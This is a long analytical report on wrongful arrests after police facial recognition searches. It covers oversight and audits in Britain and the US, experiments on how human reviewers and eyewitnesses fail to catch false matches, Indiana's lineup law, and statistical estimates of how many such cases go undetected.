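The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, also learned of the bias late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had found out only the week before. She called this disappointing, since her staff had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

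In 2025 the inspectorate, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" stored photo searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT as data shows 250K*. Its November 2026 inspection was more critical. According to the summary in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. Inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on these matches without enough other checks, and did not always record their searches.

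The finding about over-reliance comes close to addressing outcomes, because it concerns what officers did with a match. But about 216,000 searches returned a possible match, and nobody seems to know how many of those searches returned the right person.

Other British reviews found similar gaps. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* concluded that stored photo searches in Scotland were lawful and ethical. It also told the national police force to collect better data on how effective the searches were, according to FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*. The reviewers could evidently judge whether the searches were legal without good evidence of how well they worked.

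### Why live cameras reveal more of their errors

British police also use live facial recognition. Cameras in a public place compare passing faces with a watchlist of people police are looking for, and the system alerts nearby officers when a face scores above the cut-off. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament.

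Officials publish much better data on live facial recognition cameras than on searches of stored photos. The government table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* lists the watchlist size, cut-off score, number of faces seen, and correct and incorrect alerts for each deployment, with incorrect interventions listed separately. At Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, the cameras scanned 3,571 faces across three deployments and produced one alert, which was correct.

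The Metropolitan Police ran a longer pilot in Croydon, south London, and announced that it had scanned almost half a million people with "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the number. The police have no such figure, verified or not, for wrong matches in searches of stored photos.

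An officer can often check a live facial recognition alert within minutes. The alert matches a passerby to a known person on the watchlist, say John Smith. If the passerby's documents show that he is someone else, the alert was false.

After a search of stored photos, an identity check cannot show whether the match is correct, because the unknown person is the one in the probe image. When Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, his driver's license would have confirmed that he was the man on the candidate list, but it could not show whether he was the man in the store. Police could have tested that only with evidence about the theft or about where he had been, and nobody had to report the result to the analyst who had supplied his name.

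The smaller watchlists also reduce false matches. One of the lists at Holyhead had 4,867 entries, whereas the Police National Database, where British police search stored photos, holds over 16.5 million facial records. If the Holyhead system compared each face it scanned once with everyone on the list, the three deployments together made about 11.4 million comparisons, fewer than a single search of the whole national database. With the same software and cut-off, one such search would be expected to produce more false matches than all three deployments combined.

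The figures for live facial recognition depend on police to decide which alerts were incorrect, and they do not count people on the watchlist who walked past undetected. The false alert rate can also be low per face scanned but high per alert. If a system scans 500,000 people and produces two alerts, one of them false, the rate is 1 in 500,000 per face scanned but 1 in 2 per alert.

Regular checks seem to make it easier to act on a problem. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's audits found forces complied better with data protection rules in live use than in stored photo searches. Live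 cameras attract more protest because they scan everyone who walks by, which may have pushed police to keep better records of them.

The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for such technologies. The watchdog could help most by requiring police forces to report what happened after a stored-photo search, because they already report most of this for live cameras.

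### What an audit of outcomes would need

No official audit appears to have been the first to find any of the known wrongful arrests. Defense lawyers, reporters and the arrested people themselves exposed them, and officials sometimes confirmed them later. Audits may still be able to find such cases. Of those described here, only Detroit's was meant to review past arrests one by one, and its results are not public.

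An audit of outcomes would have to start with a complete list of searches, including those that other agencies or private investigators ran for the department. A log of the department's own searches would not have included the one that led police to Kimberlee Williams, because Maryland police received the result in an email from a bank. The auditors would then link each search to the person identified, and that person to any arrest, charge, dismissal or conviction. They should include guilty pleas, because an innocent person who pleaded guilty would otherwise look like a correct match.

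The hardest step is deciding whether police had the right person. Comparing the two photos again would repeat the original mistake. Auditors would need evidence that does not depend on facial resemblance, such as fingerprints from the scene, phone location records or proof that the arrested person was at work at the time. They could also rerun the old probe image with newer software. If the culprit's photo has entered the gallery since the arrest, it may now rank above the photo of the person police chose, though that result would only be a reason to investigate further.

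The work would be manageable in a city like Detroit, where searches in 2020 and 2023 together produced about 109 possible matches. For larger systems, auditors could examine a random sample of arrests. If they examined 300 and found no innocent people, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the arrests were wrong. That calculation assumes they would recognize every wrongful arrest in the sample, but they would miss some. They would have to publish the number of cases they could not resolve, because an innocent person with no alibi would probably be among them.

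## Experiments: why human checks miss false matches

Police policies rely on analysts, officers and witnesses to catch the software's mistakes. The known wrongful arrests cannot show how often these checks fail, because when a check works, there is no wrongful arrest to report. Experiments can measure the failure rate because the researchers know who is in every picture.

The chance that an innocent person gets past both the software and a witness is

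P(software picks him) × P(witness picks him, given that the software did)

Suppose that, across all cases, witnesses wrongly pick an innocent suspect in one lineup out of 12. Lineups would stop fewer than 11 of every 12 false facial recognition matches. The software chooses a person from thousands or millions because his face resembles the culprit's, and the witness is looking for the same resemblance.

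The psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald (2026) points out in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* that a false fingerprint match differs from a false face match. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print connected with the Madrid train bombings. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. People with similar fingerprints don't tend to look alike, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no special reason to pick Mayfield from a lineup.

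This problem existed before face recognition. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth, whom a crime victim wrongly identified on the street. Four more victims then picked him from police lineups. If all five were responding to the same likeness, the later four identifications added much less evidence than four independent ones would have. The same reasoning applies to the two eyewitnesses who picked Jalil Richardson in Jacksonville.

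### Look-alikes in a lineup

In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published an experiment on how people judge lineups when software picks the suspect. In the experiment, 104 students at the University of Notre Dame judged a total of 622 lineups.

Each student first studied a mugshot of a "culprit" and then sorted eight more photos into two piles, four of him and four of other men. They had to sort the photos correctly before going on, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw a lineup of six photos, one at a time, and said whether each showed the culprit. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the stranger whom a face recognition program had ranked as most similar. This look-alike came from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The other five photos in each culprit's lineups stayed the same, so only the look-alike changed.

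| Gallery searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 photos | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| 5,000 photos | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| About 24,000 photos | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

The two smaller galleries gave almost the same results. With the largest, students picked the innocent look-alike more than twice as often, a statistically significant increase.

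In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should be no more likely to be picked than any one of the fillers. Dividing the filler picks by five gives the rate for an average filler. Students picked the look-alike found in the 500-photo gallery about 1.3 times as often as an average filler, and the one found in the 24,000-photo gallery about 2.4 times as often. A detective could look through 500 mugshots by hand, but the greater risk appeared only with a gallery so large that police would need software to search it.

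The results also give a rough idea of how much a witness's pick is worth as evidence:

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect ÷ how often they pick an innocent one)

When the culprit was in the lineup, students picked him about 54 percent of the time. That is about 6.6 times as often as they picked a look-alike from the smallest gallery and 2.7 times as often as one from the largest. If the suspect has a 10 percent chance of being guilty before the lineup, a pick raises that chance to about 42 percent with the smallest gallery and 23 percent with the largest. If a still larger gallery produced a look-alike whom witnesses picked as often as the culprit, a pick would not be evidence of guilt.

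Look-alikes also make errors harder to count. When a witness picks a filler, police know she is wrong, and Fitzgerald cites field studies in which this happened in 24 percent of lineups. One could estimate the hidden errors from these known ones by assuming that witnesses pick an innocent suspect as often as an average filler. In the lineups from the largest gallery, this method would put the rate of innocent-suspect picks at 8.5 percent, less than half the true rate of 20.2 percent.

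Argueta and colleagues' evidence that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong picks is weaker than their summary suggests. On a scale from 1 to 10, average confidence was 5.80 with the 500-photo gallery, 5.44 with 5,000 and 6.18 with 24,000. The largest gallery differed significantly from the middle one (p = .012) but not from the smallest (p = .205). These averages also include students who picked a filler. Students who picked someone when the culprit was present were more confident, averaging 7.46, so a witness's certainty is some evidence of accuracy. But it does not rule out an error like the one in Robert Dillon's case, where the witness was "100%" sure.

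Although the experiment used many lineups, only six culprits appeared in the lineups from the largest gallery, so the main result depends on six look-alikes. One or two unusually close resemblances could account for much of it. Two of the six culprits were also new, because the researchers had to replace two from the earlier phase. A repeat with several dozen culprits would be more convincing than one with several hundred more students.

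All the mugshots showed Black men, the group with the most usable photos. The researchers did not record the students' race, so they could not test whether the effect is stronger when a witness and a suspect are of different races. People generally find it harder to tell apart faces of another race.

Police galleries are far larger than the experiment's, and Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger there. Even if only one in 20 of the 49 million photos in Michigan's gallery showed a Black man, that would be about 2.5 million, roughly a hundred times the largest gallery in the experiment. But the researchers searched with a clear mugshot. A search with a grainy still finds people who resemble the still, and they may not look much like the man the witness saw. A poor probe image could therefore weaken the effect while a larger gallery strengthens it, and the experiment does not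 show which matters more.

### Reviewers who compare two photos

Analysts and officers don't need to remember a face, since they can look at both pictures for as long as they like. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) reported how well people compare faces this way. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the study.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality portraits of about 2,000 people and looked for pairs of strangers with high similarity scores. They sorted these pairs into three bands by score. An algorithm would accept a pair in the lowest band at a cut-off that lets through 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, but reject it at 1 in 10,000. It would accept a pair in the highest band at 1 in 100,000, but reject it at 1 in a million. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm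 from each band to make the test hard.

They then showed the pairs to 801 reviewers with no training in face comparison. Each reviewer judged 12 pairs, nine of strangers and three of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's score. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the stranger pairs as matches in the lowest band and 21 percent in the highest. The rate for the middle band, inferred from the published statistics, was about 10 percent.

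If people's errors were unrelated to the software's, the rate would have been the same in all three bands. Even in the highest band, untrained reviewers caught about four in five false matches, so human review is still useful.

Stricter cut-offs make errors harder for people to spot, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but they still reduce the number of false matches that get past both the algorithm and the reviewers. From the lowest band to the highest, the algorithm's false matches become about 100 times rarer, while the share of them that reviewers miss rises by a factor of only 2.5. The number that get past both therefore falls by a factor of about 40.

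Police often search without a cut-off, so they do not get this benefit. In these searches, a larger gallery makes the faces on the candidate list more like those in the highest band, and nothing shortens the list to compensate.

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but reviewers missed the mistakes of some more often than those of others. In the highest band, the share they missed ranged from about 17 to 29 percent, going by the published statistics. A police department that chose software for its accuracy alone could get the product whose errors its analysts are worst at catching. Each of these figures depends on only three pairs of faces, though, so the ranking might change with other photos.

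The study's conditions probably made the reviewers seem more accurate than police would be. The photos were clear, and no one had told the reviewers that a computer considered the faces a match. Most of the pairs showed different people, so anyone inclined to answer "different" would score better. Reviewers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person. An analyst that cautious would often reject the right suspect, and a department that wants to solve cases may not accept that.

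Trained reviewers might do better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a passport system. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. That software is now very old, but better software doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Eden Clothier and others in which newer algorithms made reviewers less accurate, because the strangers on the lists looked more like the person in the probe image.

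Practice may matter more than a job title. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study in which novices made errors 19 percent of the time. Professionals who did up to ten reviews a day did worse, at 24 percent, while those who did more than 50 a day made errors 10 percent of the time. Detroit ran nine face searches in 2025, which would give an analyst very little practice.

### Scores and criminal records

Police reviewers usually see more than the two faces they are comparing. The screen may show a similarity score or a candidate's criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether such details change how people see the faces.

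Researchers asked 149 adults, recruited online, to act as face examiners. In one task, participants compared a probe image with three candidates labeled with scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, participants were told that one candidate had committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the crime, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned these details at random, and all the candidates were presumably innocent.

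The scores changed how similar the faces seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the likeness of the candidate with a score of 98 at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.20 for the candidate with a score of 84. But the scores had no effect on whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

Criminal records did affect the choice. Among the 84 people who picked someone in that task, 51 percent chose the man with similar past crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. (Another 26 percent chose the man who had been in prison at the time, so some of them were probably not reading closely. Most participants also failed an attention check.)

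In Kimberlee Williams's case, the Maryland detective gave her earlier arrest and his own comparison of the photos as two reasons to suspect her, but knowing about the arrest may have made the faces look more alike to him.

The experiment can't show that a criminal record is more misleading than a score, because race could explain the difference. The men in the task with scores were white, the men in the task with records were Black, and most participants were white. The participants also weren't professionals. Stewart and Kukucka doubt that training would protect people from this kind of bias, but nobody appears to have tested that with police face examiners.

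They recommend hiding scores and personal details until a reviewer has recorded a decision, and having a colleague repeat the comparison without knowing the answer. This would make the reviewers' judgments somewhat more independent. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes a study in which combining separate judgments by people and algorithms gave nearly perfect accuracy. It notes, however, that in practice people usually check an answer the algorithm has already given.

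They also suggest that a police department add photos of people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, to the candidate list. An analyst who picked one would clearly be wrong, like a witness who picks a filler in a lineup. Over many searches, the department would learn roughly how often its analysts choose the wrong face, without solving the cases first.

### Poor images

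Real probe images are often much worse than the photos in these tests. Merino and colleagues asked 100 untrained students and university employees to compare 320 pairs of faces, with up to 15 seconds for each pair. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs and reduced the resolution of one photo in each, leaving the other sharp.

Participants were right 66 percent of the time when the centers of the eyes were 30 pixels apart, 51 percent at 10 pixels, and 36 percent at 5 pixels. (The last figure is below 50 percent partly because "unsure" apparently did not count as a correct answer.) Their certainty fell much less, from 79 to 71 percent on the researchers' scale. An analyst's stated confidence about a very grainy image is almost no evidence that he is right.

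A face recognition program judged the same pairs and was right 95 percent of the time at 10 pixels, but it failed at 5 pixels, where it did worse than people. So at some levels of image quality, software still works fairly well but a person's review is little better than a guess. For such images, a reviewer can do more good by refusing to run the search than by confirming its result. However, the researchers shrank clear mugshots, and a real surveillance image may also be blurred, dark or taken from above.

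Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested how defects such as blur and a turned head affect searches. They generated artificial faces so that they could vary each defect in small steps, and ran searches against galleries of 167 faces. Poor images mostly caused the software to miss the right person. False matches were most common when the image was close to its original quality.

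Blur reduced false matches because the software used a fixed cut-off. A blurred photo is less similar to everyone, including strangers, so fewer strangers reach the cut-off. This should not reassure police who search without one. Their candidate list is as long as before, and blur also lowers the score of the culprit's own photo, so strangers can rank above it. Even with a cut-off, very bright or low-contrast images could produce many false matches.

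Cuellar and colleagues still defend face recognition. They cite a false match rate of 0.0001 percent, compared with error rates of 0.1 percent for fingerprints and about 1 percent for firearms, and argue that police should regard face recognition as a valuable tool if it is properly validated and regulated. The comparison makes face recognition look better than it should, because its figure comes from single comparisons of good images, whereas one police search can make millions of comparisons.

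### Differences between groups

False matches are also more common for some groups than others. In the experiment with artificial faces, the software made more false matches for Black people, especially Black women. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because only about 5 percent of the generated faces were Black and another program had assigned the racial labels. Government tests found a gap in the same direction. In 2019, NIST found that algorithms falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, according to Fox News' *Leaders call for temporary halt of artificial intelligence development*.

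NIST now publishes such comparisons for each algorithm. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that testers compare portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. They set one cut-off for each algorithm, at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall give a false match, then measure the false match rate separately for 50 groups. The gaps can still be very large; in Grother's example of young men born in different places, the highest rate was about 600 times the lowest. Each result applies only to the algorithm tested, so a police department can learn about its own only from a test of the version it uses.

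Better photography would not remove these gaps. According to NIST, poor lighting mainly makes software miss true matches, while false matches occur even in perfect images, mostly because two people's faces are similar. In a search of many photos, the gaps grow if both the gallery and the people being searched for include the affected group. A human reviewer may then have to judge more look-alikes from the groups whose faces the reviewer finds hardest to tell apart.

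### Who is to blame

Defenders of the technology say officers misused a lead. Merino and colleagues note that in the known cases, police often failed to check alibis or collect important evidence. Many of the case files support this. Detroit police knew that no witness had described a pregnant carjacker, and the Jacksonville Beach officer had heard Dillon say he had never been to the town.

Critics reply that the tool predictably misleads the people who check its matches. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* argues that the software and its users may compound each other's mistakes. It also suggests that removing the risk of bias may be impossible, because a face inevitably reveals things like race and expression. The ACLU's Yu and Wessler similarly argue that the resemblance itself can mislead people. On this view, telling officers to confirm a lead is not enough, because the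 most obvious ways to do so, comparing the photos and asking a witness, rely on that resemblance.

The experiments support the critics' central point. In the laboratory, a witness's lineup pick was weaker evidence when software had found the suspect in a large gallery, and reviewers missed more false matches when the software's score was higher. An officer could hold a lineup in good faith, believe he had followed department policy, and still arrest an innocent person because the resemblance that caused the false match also led the witness to pick that person.

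The experiments also offer some support for human checks, because they show that a close likeness makes mistakes more likely but not inevitable. Untrained volunteers rejected most of the false matches they saw, and about 80 percent of the students rejected the look-alike even when it came from the largest gallery.

Experiments can't divide the blame for a particular arrest. The victim at first put Christopher Gatlin's photo in the discard pile, and officers then steered him toward it, so that mistake was mostly the officers' fault. In Richardson's case, two people who had each spent about half an hour with the culprit picked the wrong man, so it is easier to see how a reasonably careful officer could have believed them. Dillon's case has elements of both.

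Part of the dispute is whether "the officer should have checked" is an adequate answer. It is a fair criticism of an officer who ignores an alibi, but it is a poor safety plan because it relies on checks that tend to fail in the same cases as the software. Now that researchers have measured this, police chiefs and lawmakers who still accept a lineup as sufficient confirmation share the responsibility.

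### Indiana's rule on lineups

Indiana law bars police from holding a lineup after a face search "unless there is other evidence" against the suspect, according to the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), not in 2026, the date Argueta and colleagues give.

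The rule addresses the problem directly, although it came a year before the lineup experiment and was part of a broader reform. Supporters wanted to prevent wrongful convictions like that of Leon Benson, who spent nearly 25 years in prison after a witness misidentified him in a 1998 murder. *The Indiana Lawyer*'s "State legislation would change police lineups" describes the face recognition rule as separate from the four standard lineup practices that advocates were seeking. The rule follows the same principle as a recommendation that Argueta and colleagues quote, in which psychologists advise those who run eyewitness identifications that there should be evidence against a person before anyone puts him in a lineup.

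The lineup formula shows why this helps. The law raises the chance that the suspect is guilty before the witness sees the photos, though it doesn't make her more accurate. With a look-alike from the largest gallery, a pick raised a 10 percent chance of guilt to only 23 percent. If other evidence had already brought the chance to 50 percent, the same pick would raise it to about 73 percent. The requirement also prevents police who have only a match from getting a mistaken pick to rely on.

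The Indiana rule does not say that the other evidence must be independent of the suspect's appearance, while Detroit's settlement requires "independent and reliable" evidence. An Indiana officer might argue that his own comparison of the photos or an old arrest for a similar crime was enough. Accepting either would defeat the rule's purpose. The rule also covers only lineups, so it would not have prevented the arrest of Nijeer Parks, whose match an officer confirmed by looking at two pictures.

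*Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (Sanford, 2025) notes that the law also does not require a double-blind lineup, in which the officer showing the photos does not know who the suspect is. Such an officer could not have steered the victim in Gatlin's case toward Gatlin's photo. An early version of the bill called for a recent photo of the suspect, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025). In Porcha Woodruff's lineup, Detroit police used an old driver's license photo even though a newer one existed.

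The bill the Senate committee approved allowed judges to exclude an identification if police broke the lineup rules. A defense lawyer can ask for this only if she knows police ran a face search. If officers leave the search out of their report, as police in Evansville, Indiana, did before the law, a lineup that breaks the new rule will look like an ordinary one.

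## Statistical estimates: how long detection took and how many cases are missing

Laboratory tests give error rates for single checks, such as a lineup or a comparison of two photos. Calculating the number of wrongful arrests from those rates would also require knowing how many face searches US police run and how many end in an arrest, and nobody has counted either. The alternative is to start from the 17 known cases, work out how long each stayed hidden, and estimate how many others remain hidden.

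### From arrest to first public report

The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 of the 17 cases. In a thirteenth, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024, and Biometric Update had covered the case by July 2025. For the other four (Jason Killinger, Alain Vizcay Osorio, Jalil Richardson and the man known as Nick), at least one of the two months is uncertain.

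| Person | Arrest | Release or end of case | First public report | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Feb 2019 | Released after 10 days | Dec 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | Released after 3 days | July 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Jan 2020 | Case dropped Jan 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | Released Dec 2021 | Apr 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | Aug 2021 | Case dropped Mar 2024 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
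| Alonzo Sawyer | Mar 2022 | – | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Nov 2022 | Released after 6 days | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Feb 2023 | Case ended Mar 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Robert Dillon | Aug 2024 | Released after 1 night | By July 2025 | 11 at most |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Oct 2024 | – | Jan 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | Apr 2025 | Released after 2 days | Aug 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Released Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | 8 |
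| Beau Burgess | Aug 2025 | – | Feb 2026 | 6 |

(The complaint gives no release dates for Sawyer, Lorenzano-Nunez or Burgess.)

The median delay is 11 months. The average is higher, about 15 months, because two cases took more than three years. If a local outlet reported Dillon's arrest well before July 2025, the median could be as low as 8 months. Adding Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed in July 2024 after searching for the wrong man, would make the median 9.5 months.

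Reid and Robert Williams both learned of the face searches while still in custody, and their cases became public within months. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, though prosecutors dropped the last charges against her after six months. For the remaining 52 months, the only evidence of a face search was in records that no court had seen.

Gatlin's and Lipps's cases are the only ones in which more than half of the delay came before the date in the third column. In the other cases with such a date, at least half of the public's wait came after the person was out of jail or the case was over. Prosecutors usually knew that a case had collapsed long before any reporter did, although they did not always know that it had begun with facial recognition software.

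### Why recent delays look shorter than they are

The cases of the three people in the table arrested in 2025 took four, six and eight months to become public. For the seven people arrested between 2019 and 2022, the median delay was 12 months. Detection appears to have become twice as fast.

Most of that improvement appears only because the recent arrests have had less time to become public. An arrest from August 2025 had at most 15 months to become public by November 2026, so any case from that month with a longer delay is still missing from the table. A fair comparison includes only the older cases that also became public within 15 months. Four of the seven older cases did, and their median delay was 8 months, compared with 6 months for the 2025 arrests. With so few cases, a difference of two months could easily be due to chance.

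By the end of 2024, nobody had publicly reported a wrongful arrest from 2021. Two are now known, Gatlin's and Kimberlee Williams's, and they have the longest delays in the table. Someone who plotted the known arrests by year in 2024 might have concluded that police had stopped making this mistake in 2021.

Richardson's case fits the same pattern. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026 after he had spent almost three months in jail, so police probably arrested him early that year. WSOC-TV published *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* about a week after the dismissal. An arrest from 2026 can be on the list only if it became public this quickly.

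Statisticians correct for this by working backward from the longest delay. At each step they use only the cases that are old enough to have shown a delay of that length. Five arrests in the table were at least 58 months old in November 2026, and one of them, Kimberlee Williams's, took that long to become public. With her case set aside, seven were at least 41 months old, and one (Gatlin's) took 41. With his set aside too, eight were at least 22 months old, and one (Parks's) took 22. The estimated share that comes out within 15 months is therefore

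4/5 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 60 percent

In the uncorrected table, 3 of the 13 cases (23 percent) are slow. The correction raises that share to 40 percent, but it would be 25 percent without Kimberlee Williams's case. The median rises from 11 months to just 12. The method covers only cases that become public within about five years, so it gives no information about those that never do.

### Databases built from the news

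Researchers often use public incident databases to count AI failures. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD listed LaDonna Crutchfield's disputed arrest. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each database gets its entries.

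The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit material, mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 84 percent came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors told the researchers that they submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up alerts or search for cases.

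The OECD monitor is automated. It takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses a language model to classify each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. This produces far more entries, 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but also more duplicates. The system processes news in a moving window of four days, so two articles about the same event published a week apart can become two incidents.

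That is a serious problem for wrongful arrests, which tend to make the news several times. Over several years, reporters may cover the dismissal, then a lawsuit, a settlement and a court ruling. The OECD's *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026), an entry about Dillon, is dated June 10, 2026, the day he sued. Anyone counting incidents by date would place his arrest almost two years too late.

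Human editors also make mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* covers all eight wrongful arrests in the Washington Post's January 2025 investigation, so a researcher who counts entries will count eight people as one. The entry carries the date of the article. It lists Robert Williams's arrest under 2022 instead of 2020, and Gatlin's under December 2020, the month of the attack, although police arrested him eight months later. Williams also has his own entry, with 11 news reports attached, so a researcher who counts people may count him twice.

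These errors matter less than the cases that never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a case must pass through to be included. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. When an innocent person pleads guilty, the harm may be undetectable. Kimberlee Williams's case went unrecognized as an AI failure for years, and expungement can remove the record of a case.

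The losses compound. If each filter let through 80 percent of cases, about 26 percent would get into the database. If each let through half, fewer than 2 percent would.

A wrongful arrest should be easier to notice than many other harms from AI. It is sudden and dramatic, it happens to one identifiable person, and in the United States the reports are in English. Mengesha and colleagues say these features all make an incident likely to be recorded. They contrast such incidents with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes, where no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it. If half of the known arrests took about a year to surface, the delay for harms like the credit-scoring one is probably much longer.

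### Are these arrests becoming more common?

Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer this question for people arrested by state or local police in the United States on the basis of a face search. Their method compares the trend in the number of people harmed with the trend in exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. If both double, the technology has spread but has not become more dangerous per use. When the evidence for either trend is too weak, the method gives no verdict.

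To count the harm, the paper used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries. The search found six entries for 2022, describing six people, and six for 2024, describing between 15 and 71 people. The paper gives figures for these two years, although its stated question compares 2024 with 2025. Its second source, the ACLU's list, has two cases each for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

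The first source suggests that the harm at least doubled, and the second suggests that it did not change. The database figure for 2024 is hard to trust because some of the six entries must cover several people. In the same paper's example about chatbots and self-harm, the count rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because two news stories each described many conversations. One newspaper investigation of many arrests could have raised the count here in the same way, even if the rate of wrongful arrests did not change.

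Exposure was even harder to estimate because nobody keeps an inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of them. Federal auditors documented 60,000 searches, but those don't help because federal agencies ran them. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of places where police use the technology at all. That share was 20 percent in 2020 (54 of 268 sampled cities). They extended the trend to estimate 24 percent for 2022 and 27 percent for 2024, with a range of 20 to 41 percent for 2024.

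This is a poor substitute for a count of searches. Detroit would contribute the same amount in 2023 and 2024, even though its searches fell from 102 to 27. Mengesha and colleagues report that police searches with one commercial product doubled over the same period.

If one goes ahead with these figures anyway, exposure grew by about 13 percent between 2022 and 2024. Harm per exposure then more than doubled according to the database, but fell by about 11 percent according to the ACLU's list. Mengesha and colleagues called the trend "unclassifiable", which seems right. (They did reach a verdict on driverless cars, whose makers must report crashes.)

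Their weakest reason is that the 60,000 searches and the handful of documented arrests a year are four orders of magnitude apart. One would hope for far more searches than wrongful arrests, and the gap between them doesn't measure how uncertain either number is.

A better reason is the reporting delay. Mengesha and colleagues point out that trends can be reliable even when counts are too low, as long as the same share of cases is missing in both years. Here the missing share differs, because arrests from 2022 have had two more years to come to light than those from 2024. Press attention has also changed. Wrongful arrests could therefore have increased even though two are known from each year.

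### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. The same reasoning works for two lists of people:

total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Two such lists exist for wrongful arrests before 2025, one from the Washington Post and one from the ACLU. The names on them need checking first, because the groups that track these arrests count them differently. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described Richardson's case as the 14th known, according to Futurism. A few days later, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of people known to have been wrongfully arrested at 15.

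The Washington Post counted eight people wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches in January 2025. The AI Incident Database names seven of them: Parks, Robert Williams, Gatlin, Sawyer, Reid, Woodruff and Vernau. The eighth is almost certainly Oliver. The Post said six of its eight cases had already been in the news, and the ACLU of Florida's complaint shows six that were public by then. Oliver is the only one of those six whom the database doesn't name.

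Yu and Wessler name 11 people arrested before 2025. (Mengesha and colleagues counted ten on the ACLU's list, apparently because Kimberlee Williams appears in the text of the article and not in its bullet points.) Seven of the Post's eight are among the 11, all except Vernau. The estimate is

8 × 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 12.6

The two lists together contain 12 different people, so this would mean less than one case is missing. If Vernau is left out because the software matched him correctly, the estimate falls to 11, and none are missing.

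Both answers are wrong because neither list includes Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, as ID Tech reported. Such totals also go out of date quickly. The Post's list had seven false matches in January 2025, but by November 2026 at least 12 people wrongly arrested before 2025 were publicly known (the ACLU's 11 and Osorio), so the Post's list had left out at least five.

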